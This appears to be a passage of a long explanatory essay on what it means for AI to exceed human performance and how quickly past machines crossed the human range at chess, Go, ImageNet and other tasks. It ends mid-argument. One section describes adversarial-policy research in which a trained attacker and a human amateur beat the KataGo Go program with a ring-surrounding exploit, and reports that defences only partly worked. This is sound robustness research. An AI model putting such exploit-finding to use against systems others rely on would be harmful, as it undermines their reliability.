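# How far early AI systems would exceed human performance, and for how long

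## What does it mean for AI to exceed human performance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Programs have been better than any person at a few tasks, including chess, for decades. The general-purpose systems of 2026 beat specialists at some work but fall short of ordinary adults at other work. Many researchers expect AI to match people at most mental work at some point, perhaps soon, but they disagree about what happens after that.

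Suppose an AI system performs as well as a competent engineer this year. Three years later, its successor might be slightly better than the engineer, as a good senior colleague is, or so much better that comparing the two is no longer useful. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, nobody knows how long it would take to go from human level to far beyond it, but even the gradual scenarios under discussion last years rather than centuries.

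The length of that step affects how well people can check AI's work and adapt to it. While AI works at roughly human level, a competent person can read its work, find the mistakes and decide whether to rely on it, and schools, employers and legislatures have time to adjust. A system far above human level may produce work that nobody can check unaided. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, lists as a separate risk that AI could climb from one level of ability to the next faster than regulation or diplomacy can follow.

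### Date, margin and interval

When AI reaches human level, how far it later exceeds that level, and how long it stays near it are separate questions. Parity is when an AI system performs as well as a specified group of people on a specified set of tasks. The margin is how far a system's performance exceeds a specified human level, measured in a specified unit. The near-human interval is the time between AI reaching parity on most cognitive tasks and performing far better than the best people on them.

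The date of parity does not determine the margin by which AI will exceed human performance or the interval during which it will stay near human level. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast, estimates separately when AI will take over all of an AI company's coding and how fast it will improve afterwards. The December 2025 revision put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had. In its simulations, progress from fully automated AI research to superintelligence sometimes took months and sometimes stalled until more computing power became available. The margin and the interval can also vary independently. An AI that was 5% better than the best person at everything, and stayed there for ten years, would have a small margin and a long near-human interval, although it had passed everyone on the first day.

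### Better than whom, and under what conditions

The human range at a task is the span of performance from a beginner or typical person to the best person. It can be wide. In chess it runs from about 800 rating points for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, by the estimate in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. A system somewhere inside such a range is superhuman by one standard and mediocre by another. *Superhuman isn't well specified* takes the case of CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and that beat three of the four radiologists in its developers' comparison. It was better than 99% of humanity, since fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, and better than perhaps 75% of the people whose opinion a patient would want. (With four radiologists, the second figure is very loose.)

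The date when AI matches human performance can shift by years depending on which people it is compared with, even if everyone agrees on the test scores. On technical and scientific benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places AI past average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, and forecasts that it will pass top performers in October 2027. The human data behind these dates are sparse, so each date is rough, but the first and last are about five years apart.

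Percentiles do not remove the difficulty, because they depend on who is sampled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles among adults who already have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would count only people who are literate and fluent in English. The two samples may give similar results for everyday reasoning but not for reading X-rays, where the median adult with a school diploma would be guessing, unlike the median radiologist.

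The comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions and the same access to outside tools. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people may use tools, including AI, and suspect that the answer varies by task. For example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern driver-assistance systems reveals little about whether the car is safe enough. Evaluators can also easily set a human baseline too low by accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires them to state how much time and which resources the human participants had, because poorly equipped or unmotivated people make a model look more dangerous than it is.

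A strong human baseline takes effort to build. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at experimental research, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours on the literature beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, with equal computing budgets, equal time and the same AI model to write the code, and the best human attempt became the standard. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A system that beats this baseline has therefore beaten well-prepared specialists working without the AI advice that some of them would use at work.

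Whether an AI exceeds human performance also depends on how much can be spent running it, and people often leave this limit out. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in late 2024, on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The model scored 87.5%, compared with about 64% for the average paid online worker, but it attempted every puzzle 1,024 times. This cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while a person costs about $5.

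Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, showed what a definition looks like once its author writes such limits in. His machine must

- cover 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists,
- do each at least as well as the median person paid to do it,
- need no more than six months of training, and
- cost at most 10,000 times as much as that person.

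At 600 times the human price, o3's puzzle-solving would have passed the cost clause easily, though hardly any employer would have paid that much. Muehlhauser also noticed that because AI is far better than people at some tasks while still worse at others, a machine that reaches human level at the last occupation on the list will probably already be vastly superhuman at many of the rest. A strict bar for parity across all the occupations therefore makes the near-human interval start late.

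### AGI and superintelligence

Many disputes over artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from choices of this kind. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and under the family based on economic substitution it could not be judged without evidence about replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring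 alone, and the individual verdicts are dated because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, but it is harder to dispute that rival definitions give different answers for the same machine.

The most useful definitions for questions about AI's lead over people come from another Google DeepMind paper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and AGI has that meaning here. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed large groups of experts at virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper illustrates this standard with a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work for ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

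The comparison uses the year 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, a large enough group with unlimited time could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever outperform them. Genewein and colleagues also considered, but did not adopt, an even higher bar, at which adding a large group of people to the system would no longer improve its results.

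The older "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues has five levels of performance. "Emerging" systems equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though the scheme sets no fixed figure for "most". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the scheme for classing systems only as narrow or general, and propose five degrees of breadth instead.

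The two Google DeepMind papers define the highest level of performance very differently. Morris and colleagues also use the name ASI for a general system at their highest level, but such a system only has to outperform each person individually, by any margin, so it might still lose to a research institute. AI Futures Project requires the gap between an ASI and the best people to be twice the gap between the best people and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the standard "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". It dismisses AGI as the vaguer term because AI abilities are uneven and don't all reach a single threshold at the same time.

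| Term | Whom the AI must match or beat | Required lead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person, on most cognitive tasks | None |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | The median adult with the relevant skill, on most cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | Every individual, on most cognitive tasks | Any |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | The best people, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap from median professional to best |
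| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, at virtually all tasks | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

Two forecasters can therefore expect the same course of events and still report different near-human intervals, because one ends the interval when AI outperforms every individual and the other ends it when AI outperforms whole research fields. To prevent this, *Four Phases of AGI* names a "human-level" and a "moderately superhuman" phase before the superintelligent one. The near-human interval corresponds roughly to those two middle phases. Here, "superintelligence" without further qualification means a system far better than the best people, or than large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks.

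### Quality, speed and number

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on tasks that split into parts they can do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares these forms to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

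These are not interchangeable. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. People have long disagreed about whether numbers can make up for quality, and commenters on the same guide did too. One argued that extra minds add little, because the world now has a thousand or more times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century but has not produced a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries, which would make later minds look less productive than they are. Neither side had data that could separate the two explanations.

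An AI could match humans in the quality of its work while far exceeding them in speed and number, because software can run on faster computers and anyone who has it can copy it. Some definitions include speed, such as the "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which has to finish tasks in a thirtieth of the time that the company's best engineer needs. Burnell and colleagues measure response speed separately from cognitive ability, partly because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. Measuring speed separately seems better for judging a margin, since a single figure would hide whether the AI has better ideas or produces ordinary ones faster.

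### How the unit changes the apparent margin

Even with the people, the tasks and the kind of superiority fixed, the same lead can look large or small depending on the unit. Chess shows this well because its unit has an exact meaning. Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, which infers strength from results. If one player leads another by *d* rating points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

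expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

as set out in ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, the rules of the Irish Chess Union. Equal players expect 50% each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 1/1.01, or about 99%. The second 400 points are as long as the first on the rating scale, yet they add 8 percentage points to the expected score where the first added 41. Expressed as odds, the lead goes from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. So one and the same improvement appears to level off, to continue steadily or to explode.

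FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls its rating scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. Under its rules, a perfect score leaves the rating difference indeterminate, and the conversion table lists a nominal 800. Once a machine wins every game against people, those games no longer measure how far ahead it is. Rating it higher requires stronger opponents, which means other machines.

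Error rates behave similarly. If a system's error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, it makes half as many mistakes, but its accuracy rises by only 2.5 points, from 95% to 97.5%. Which description fits better depends on the work. If a job has twenty steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless result rises from about 36% to about 60%. Accuracy also has a ceiling. On a test where people score 95%, no system can lead by more than five points. Percentiles have a ceiling too, at 100. If the best human chess player is rated 2837, programs rated 2850 and 3700 both outrank every human, although the stronger program would be expected to take about 99% of the points in games against the weaker one. Genewein and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to measure general ability above human level with any finite practical test.

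AI Futures Project's bar avoids the ceiling by measuring AI's lead in units of the human range, but it is sensitive to where the lower end of that range is set. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives chess ratings of 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best human and 3700 for the best program. Programs earn their ratings mostly against one another, so the last figure is only loosely comparable. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2500, the gap to the best human is 337 points and the bar for superintelligence at chess is 3511, which the best program clears. If the average serious player is used instead, the gap is 1,337 points and the bar rises to 5511, leaving the program about 1,800 points short.

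## How did machines pass people at earlier tasks?

One argument that AI would spend only a short time near human level is that the human range is narrow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, makes this argument in *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He draws a line of intelligence with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. He argues that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein looks like the whole scale to people because they deal only with other people. On his line the distance is tiny, because the two have the same brain parts and a chimpanzee could not tell them apart.

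In *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay that shares its title with his later book, Nick Bostrom predicted that however long human-level AI took, the next step to superintelligence would probably be "much quicker". In a later TED talk, excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, he imagined that AI would take many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and more again to reach that of the village idiot. It would then pass the physicist Edward Witten "a few moments later". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports that Bostrom's 2014 book makes a related point about intelligence above the human level. Bostrom thinks the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

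For AI to cross the human range quickly, people must be close together on the scale of intelligence, and AI must move along it at a fairly even pace. There must also be a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that even talk of exponential growth in intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked in a single order of intelligence. A system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others has no obvious place on Yudkowsky's line.

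Yudkowsky (2013) looks for support in evolution in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation had let an early hominid do the same thinking with less brain tissue, and extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have favored a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. Among humans, the mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, though his brain was not twice the average size.

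Yudkowsky grants that the growth of the brain "tells us very little quantitatively" about the returns on larger brains, but it counts against the idea that each gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. He also knows of no reason why building minds should become much harder just above human level. Neither point measures how much engineering it would take to get from an ordinary mind to an exceptional one.

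### Grace's reply from chess

Chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, points this out in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). Backgammon programs took about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill. If general ability is a bundle of such skills, and each crosses the human range slowly and at its own time, general ability should not cross it much faster than the individual skills do.

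The similarity of human brains does not show that the range of human ability is narrow or that AI would cross it quickly. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects that inference, and AI Impacts explains why in its study of the human range. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to design or is easy to improve. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the gap between two people shows how easily a mind can be damaged. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. The same reasoning also limits Grace's side of the argument. AI Impacts concludes that human variation reveals little about the likely pace of AI, whether one uses it to argue for a fast or a slow crossing.

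Grace also argued that general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Each doubling of hardware made a chess program only about 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, whereas she estimates that doubling a person's brain size would add about 300. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so a doubling is some seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so a doubling would correspond to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence, which one author on chess talent equates with 300 Elo points. If AI scaled like that, it could cross the human range five or ten times as fast for the same growth in hardware. Grace calls the correlations "problematic", and the estimate extrapolates from normal variation in brain size to brains larger than anyone has. Yudkowsky adds that childhood nutrition and disease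 may account for part of the correlation.

### How long the crossings took

In October 2020 AI Impacts published case studies of when machines crossed the range of human performance at different tasks. For each task, the researchers looked for the first machine to match a human beginner and the first to match or beat the best people they could find data on.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
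|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | 30 or more |
| English draughts | About 1956, 1961 at the latest | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional, not the best) | About 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the best data, although the early ratings come from graphs whose sources nobody has traced. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when the Bernstein program became the first to play complete games, with an estimated rating of 800. It counts to 2006, a span of 49 years, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list while the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Counting only to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, gives 40 years. AI Impacts prefers the later date because the winner of one match isn't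 necessarily the stronger player. But machines on the strongest hardware may have passed people before 2006. In June 2005, according to *The Year 2005 in Review*, a machine called Hydra played Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, and won five games and drew one.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. Its end date is May 2017, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. The dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) are even less certain. The program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, but took the world title in 1994 when he withdrew after six draws because he had cancer. AI Impacts also found discrepancies in its sources and warns that the data are somewhat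 unreliable.

In StarCraft, AI passed most human players but not all of them. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the end of AI's crossing of the human range to December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional MaNa 5–0. MaNa had finished about thirteenth on that year's professional circuit. Ten months later, AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players (Fortune, 2019). The comparison also depends on how fast the program may issue commands, because a program can win through superhuman speed without having a better strategy.

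ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier gets five guesses at what each one shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its estimate of untrained human performance on five people, the researchers themselves and a few friends, whose median error rate was 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%. The benchmark for a trained person was an annotator who had practised on a few hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1%. A network beat that in 2015 with 4.5%. Three years is a very short time, but this may be partly because the trained benchmark was easy to beat. Nobody classifies these images for a living or competes at it, so the "best human" was one diligent annotator rather than the equivalent of a world chess champion.

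Machines can take a long time to reach professional level at a game and then pass the best players quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recalls that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AI Impacts estimates that Watson took two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level at the quiz game Jeopardy! to beating the best player. Progress in chess was slower. Professional level is a rating of about 2200, and at the average pace since 1957, a program would have needed about 15 years to get from there to Kasparov's rating. So even among board games, going from competent professional to champion took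 anywhere from months to more than a decade.

### What happened after parity

Judging by their ratings, chess programs neither sped up nor slowed down much as they passed the best human players. On the dates that AI Impacts uses, programs gained about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006. The best program on the same Swedish list was rated 3558 in July 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so the best program's lead grew from 51 points to 676 over that period. Under the Elo formula, a 51-point lead gives an expected score of 57% per game, and a 676-point lead gives 98%. Human and computer ratings are only loosely comparable, but that is unlikely to account for the steady climb.

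Progress was faster in Go than in chess. In October 2017, five months after the Ke Jie match, DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself and beat the version that had played Ke Jie in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points, or some seven or eight years of progress at the chess rate. Grace's account of Go stops in 2020, when she was writing, and she gives no reason to think that progress ended then. In draughts, a program that never loses has existed since 2007 (Geller 2007, *Checkmate for checkers*), so it can improve only in how reliably it beats opponents who make mistakes.

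On ImageNet, progress continued after 2015 but slowed. Part of the slowdown is arithmetic. The blog Freedom to Tinker models a task on which people have a fixed error rate and the machine's error rate falls exponentially. Call the human error rate *h*. If the machine's error rate halves every *T* years, then *t* years after parity its lead in accuracy is

lead = *h* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*))

The machine gains half of its maximum possible lead over people in the first *T* years after parity, a quarter in the next *T*, and so on. If each right answer is worth a fixed amount, the benefit of using the machine also grows mostly in those early years and then levels off. The blog acknowledges that the model ignores how a better solution to one task may make other tasks easier.

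Faulty labels lower the highest achievable score further. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the remaining mistakes of leading classifiers by hand and judged that nearly half were not mistakes. Both studies concern the stricter version of the task, which allows one guess per image. A classifier that recognised everything would still lose marks on such a test, so the flat curve after 2015 is weak evidence that machine vision had stopped improving.

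### People and chess engines as a team

People remained useful at chess after Deep Blue's victory. In "freestyle" tournaments, entrants could use any mix of people and computers, and the human-machine teams became known as "centaurs". Two Hydra machines entered one of these events in June 2005, the same month Hydra decisively beat Adams, and both were eliminated before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs with three computers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, beat teams that included strong grandmasters. Another machine in the event, playing alone, did very well in the qualifier but struggled against titled players who had engines (ChessBase, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle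 tournament*).

People rated 1400 to 1700 could not have been adding better chess moves than the engines. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person mostly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. People could also steer the search away from lines not worth the computer's time, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages*. The engines' ability was uneven even within a single game. They calculated far better than anyone, but they had blind spots, and a person with several engines could find some of them.

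The advantage of human-computer teams over chess engines playing alone faded over several years, and no single result marks its end. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first of 112 entrants in the June 2007 qualifier for the sixth Freestyle tournament. According to Business Insider, teams were generally ahead of lone engines in 90-minute games as of 2008, but "increasingly" were not after that. In a 30-player event in 2014, entrants could choose each round whether to play as a centaur (a human working with an engine) or let an engine play alone. Anson Williams's team Intagrand won with 20½ points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess. The writer Kevin Kelly counted 53 wins for centaurs and 42 for engines alone, but this narrow edge is hard to interpret without knowing how many games each side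 played.

*Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* shows how the partnership between people and engines stopped working. A grandmaster using the older engine Rybka faced Stockfish, a newer program rated about 3400. In a difficult position he "blindly followed" Rybka's first choice and lost a pawn, which nearly always meant losing the game against such an opponent. A person who can no longer tell when the engine is wrong can only copy it. Marginal Revolution reported that by February 2024, teams of people and engines had made no sense "for years". Choosing between engines had become useful again because newer ones work on different principles, but a program now did the choosing. People could still contribute for at least eleven years after Deep Blue's win, and possibly for seventeen.

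### Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

The result in Go was stranger, because people found a way to beat the machine unaided. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), attacked KataGo, a free program far stronger than any professional. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it, with a reward for each win. The attacker, which amateurs could easily beat, won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

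The attacker's most effective method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the group, though a competent human player would have seen it coming. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

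Repairs have only partly worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was the training KataGo's developers had already given it on positions from the known attack. The second was nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other in turn, and the third was a Go program with a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defended programs, mostly with variations on the same ring.

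These games complicate the Go dates above. Grace inferred that AlphaGo had passed Ke Jie partly by reasoning that if the October version beats the May version, and the May version holds its own against Ke Jie, then the October version should beat Ke Jie. Ratings also assume that wins carry over in this way. Yet amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs who do not know the trick. The inference is probably sound for AlphaGo, since Ke Jie had no such trick. But "superhuman" in the table means better than people who play normally. This distinction matters little for a Go program, but it matters more in work such as fraud detection, where someone has a reason to look for the weak spot.

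### How well the record carries over to general AI

The tasks in the table are not a fair sample. A commenter on the Slate Star Codex post observed that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like filling in spreadsheets. Calculators surpassed everyone at arithmetic almost immediately, but such lists rarely include it. Grace acknowledged in 2015 that arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks took years rather than decades. Leaving them out makes crossings look slower than they typically are. But researchers also chose games because a program can easily play millions of them and the score is always clear. Most jobs lack these advantages, so the focus on games makes crossings look faster.

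Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort. Hobbyists and small academic groups did most of the work during StarCraft's two decades. DeepMind and the game's publisher announced their project in November 2016, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, and AlphaStar beat MaNa 25 months later. In draughts, the Chinook team began work in 1989, five years before the title match. If a crossing takes two to five years once a capable, funded team takes it on, the long histories reflect when people became interested as much as how wide the human range is. General AI now attracts more money than any game ever did.

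The type of program also made a difference. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Because the number of sequences multiplies with each extra move, exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady increase in depth. That would produce the slow, even climb in the ratings, however wide or narrow the human range was. The quick crossings in this record (ImageNet, the last stage of Go, and StarCraft under DeepMind) all came after 2012 and used deep neural networks, which learn what to look for. They also had far more computing power, and five tasks are too few to separate the two causes.

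Slate Star Codex considers another explanation for slow crossings, that a machine's abilities are rarely all at the same human level. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but copes worse with ice or a deer, and its average performance happens to fall within the human range. The author still finds it surprising that such averages fall there so often. If this explanation is right, the time a system spends "near human level" is mostly the time engineers need to fix its worst weaknesses.

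Language models are the most direct test of Grace's argument about bundles of skills, because the same round of training improves one model at law, chemistry and programming together. They have gone from ordinary to expert human scores in a few years. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) reported 34.5% for ordinary online workers and estimated 89.8% for experts. OpenAI's GPT-3 already scored 43.9% in that paper, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% a little over three years later, in December 2023, by sampling 32 lines of reasoning for each question. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) reported about 40% for a doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. Google's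 Minerva passed the student in June 2022 with 50%, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist in September 2024 with 95% on a 500-problem sample.

Machines passed specialists on the GPQA science questions in less than a year. Rein and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions so that skilled people from other fields would get them wrong even with internet access. Those people scored 34%, specialists 65% and GPT-4 39%. Ten months later, o1 scored about 78% on the hardest subset, where OpenAI had measured specialists at about 70%.

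These benchmarks resemble ImageNet more than chess, and they share some of its weaknesses. A test has a maximum score, its questions can leak into the training data, and its designers usually pick a difficulty just beyond the models of the day, which shortens the time before models pass it. Passing a chemistry exam is also a lesser achievement than doing a chemist's job. The Rosetta Stone comparison pools many technical benchmarks, so it is less affected by the quirks of any single test. In it, models go from the level of average people to that of top performers in about five years, though the last step is still a forecast. That is much faster than chess programs, which took decades, but much slower than the few moments in Bostrom's talk.

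## Does the difficulty of reproducing human cognition keep early systems close to human level?

Language models went from ordinary to expert scores on written tests in only a few years, but written tests cover only part of what people can do. Some researchers think the rest of human cognition is so hard to reproduce that AI will match people very late, or never. Even if they are right, concluding that the first systems to match people would stay close to human level for a long time requires an extra assumption, which the main arguments for difficulty don't supply.

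### Skills that evolution refined

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation of why some human abilities are hard to engineer. In *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in You On AI Field Guide's *Moravec's Paradox*, he observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold the results of a billion years of evolution, and that deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works because these older parts support it. People also use the older skills without noticing how, so they cannot explain them to a programmer.

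Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill is not hard for machines to match just because it evolved long ago. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Erdil adds that the skill must have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. Communication meets this condition less well, because a talent for it is of little use to an animal whose companions lack it.

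Erdil also offers a rough test for which tasks AI will take over first. People differ little in traits that evolution has refined heavily, so nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. One mathematician, however, can easily be ten times as productive as another. Among tasks that take people equally long to learn, AI should therefore first take over those with the widest gap between the median person and the best. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate mathematics, scientific research and software engineering before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

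This account explains uneven ability well, but it gives no reason to expect a small margin over humans. If evolution has barely refined abstract reasoning, people are probably further from the best possible performance at reasoning than at walking or catching a ball. An AI that matched people at mathematics would have plenty of room to improve, even while robots still struggled to climb stairs.

### Minds made of many parts

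The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, argues that human cognition is hard to reproduce because a mind has so many parts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him comparing brains to ecosystems, cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". Hanson thinks that each mental task draws on many distinct modules. This would explain why people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, even if no single ingredient makes a mind intelligent. He also says that in sixty years of AI research, the choice of high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance.

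On this view, no single insight can make a machine better at everything, so engineers have to improve the parts one by one. Hanson was arguing against the scenario in which one small team finds a powerful design and overtakes the rest of the world within months. Thousands of firms that improve different parts and sell them to one another could still make fast progress together.

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated that scenario between 2008 and 2013, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares their predictions with later events. Hanson correctly expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread easily between projects. He also put more weight than Yudkowsky on computing power, which turned out to be central. But he thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff hand-coded common-sense knowledge as millions of logical statements, and machine learning has since surpassed Cyc at nearly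 everything. Hanson's piecemeal view therefore looks about half right. Capable systems did need a mass of detail, but they acquired most of it when developers applied one general learning method to huge amounts of text, without having to build the parts separately.

### A proof about learning from human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They present a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which means that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic resources would suffice. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and make the engineer's task as easy as they can:

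- Human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that reproduces it exists.
- The engineer can draw error-free samples, each of which pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it.
- The engineer may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The finished program only has to fit within some memory limit *K*.

The pass mark is low too. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. A program that chose at random would pick a human-like behaviour with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The engineer's program *A* has to do slightly better:

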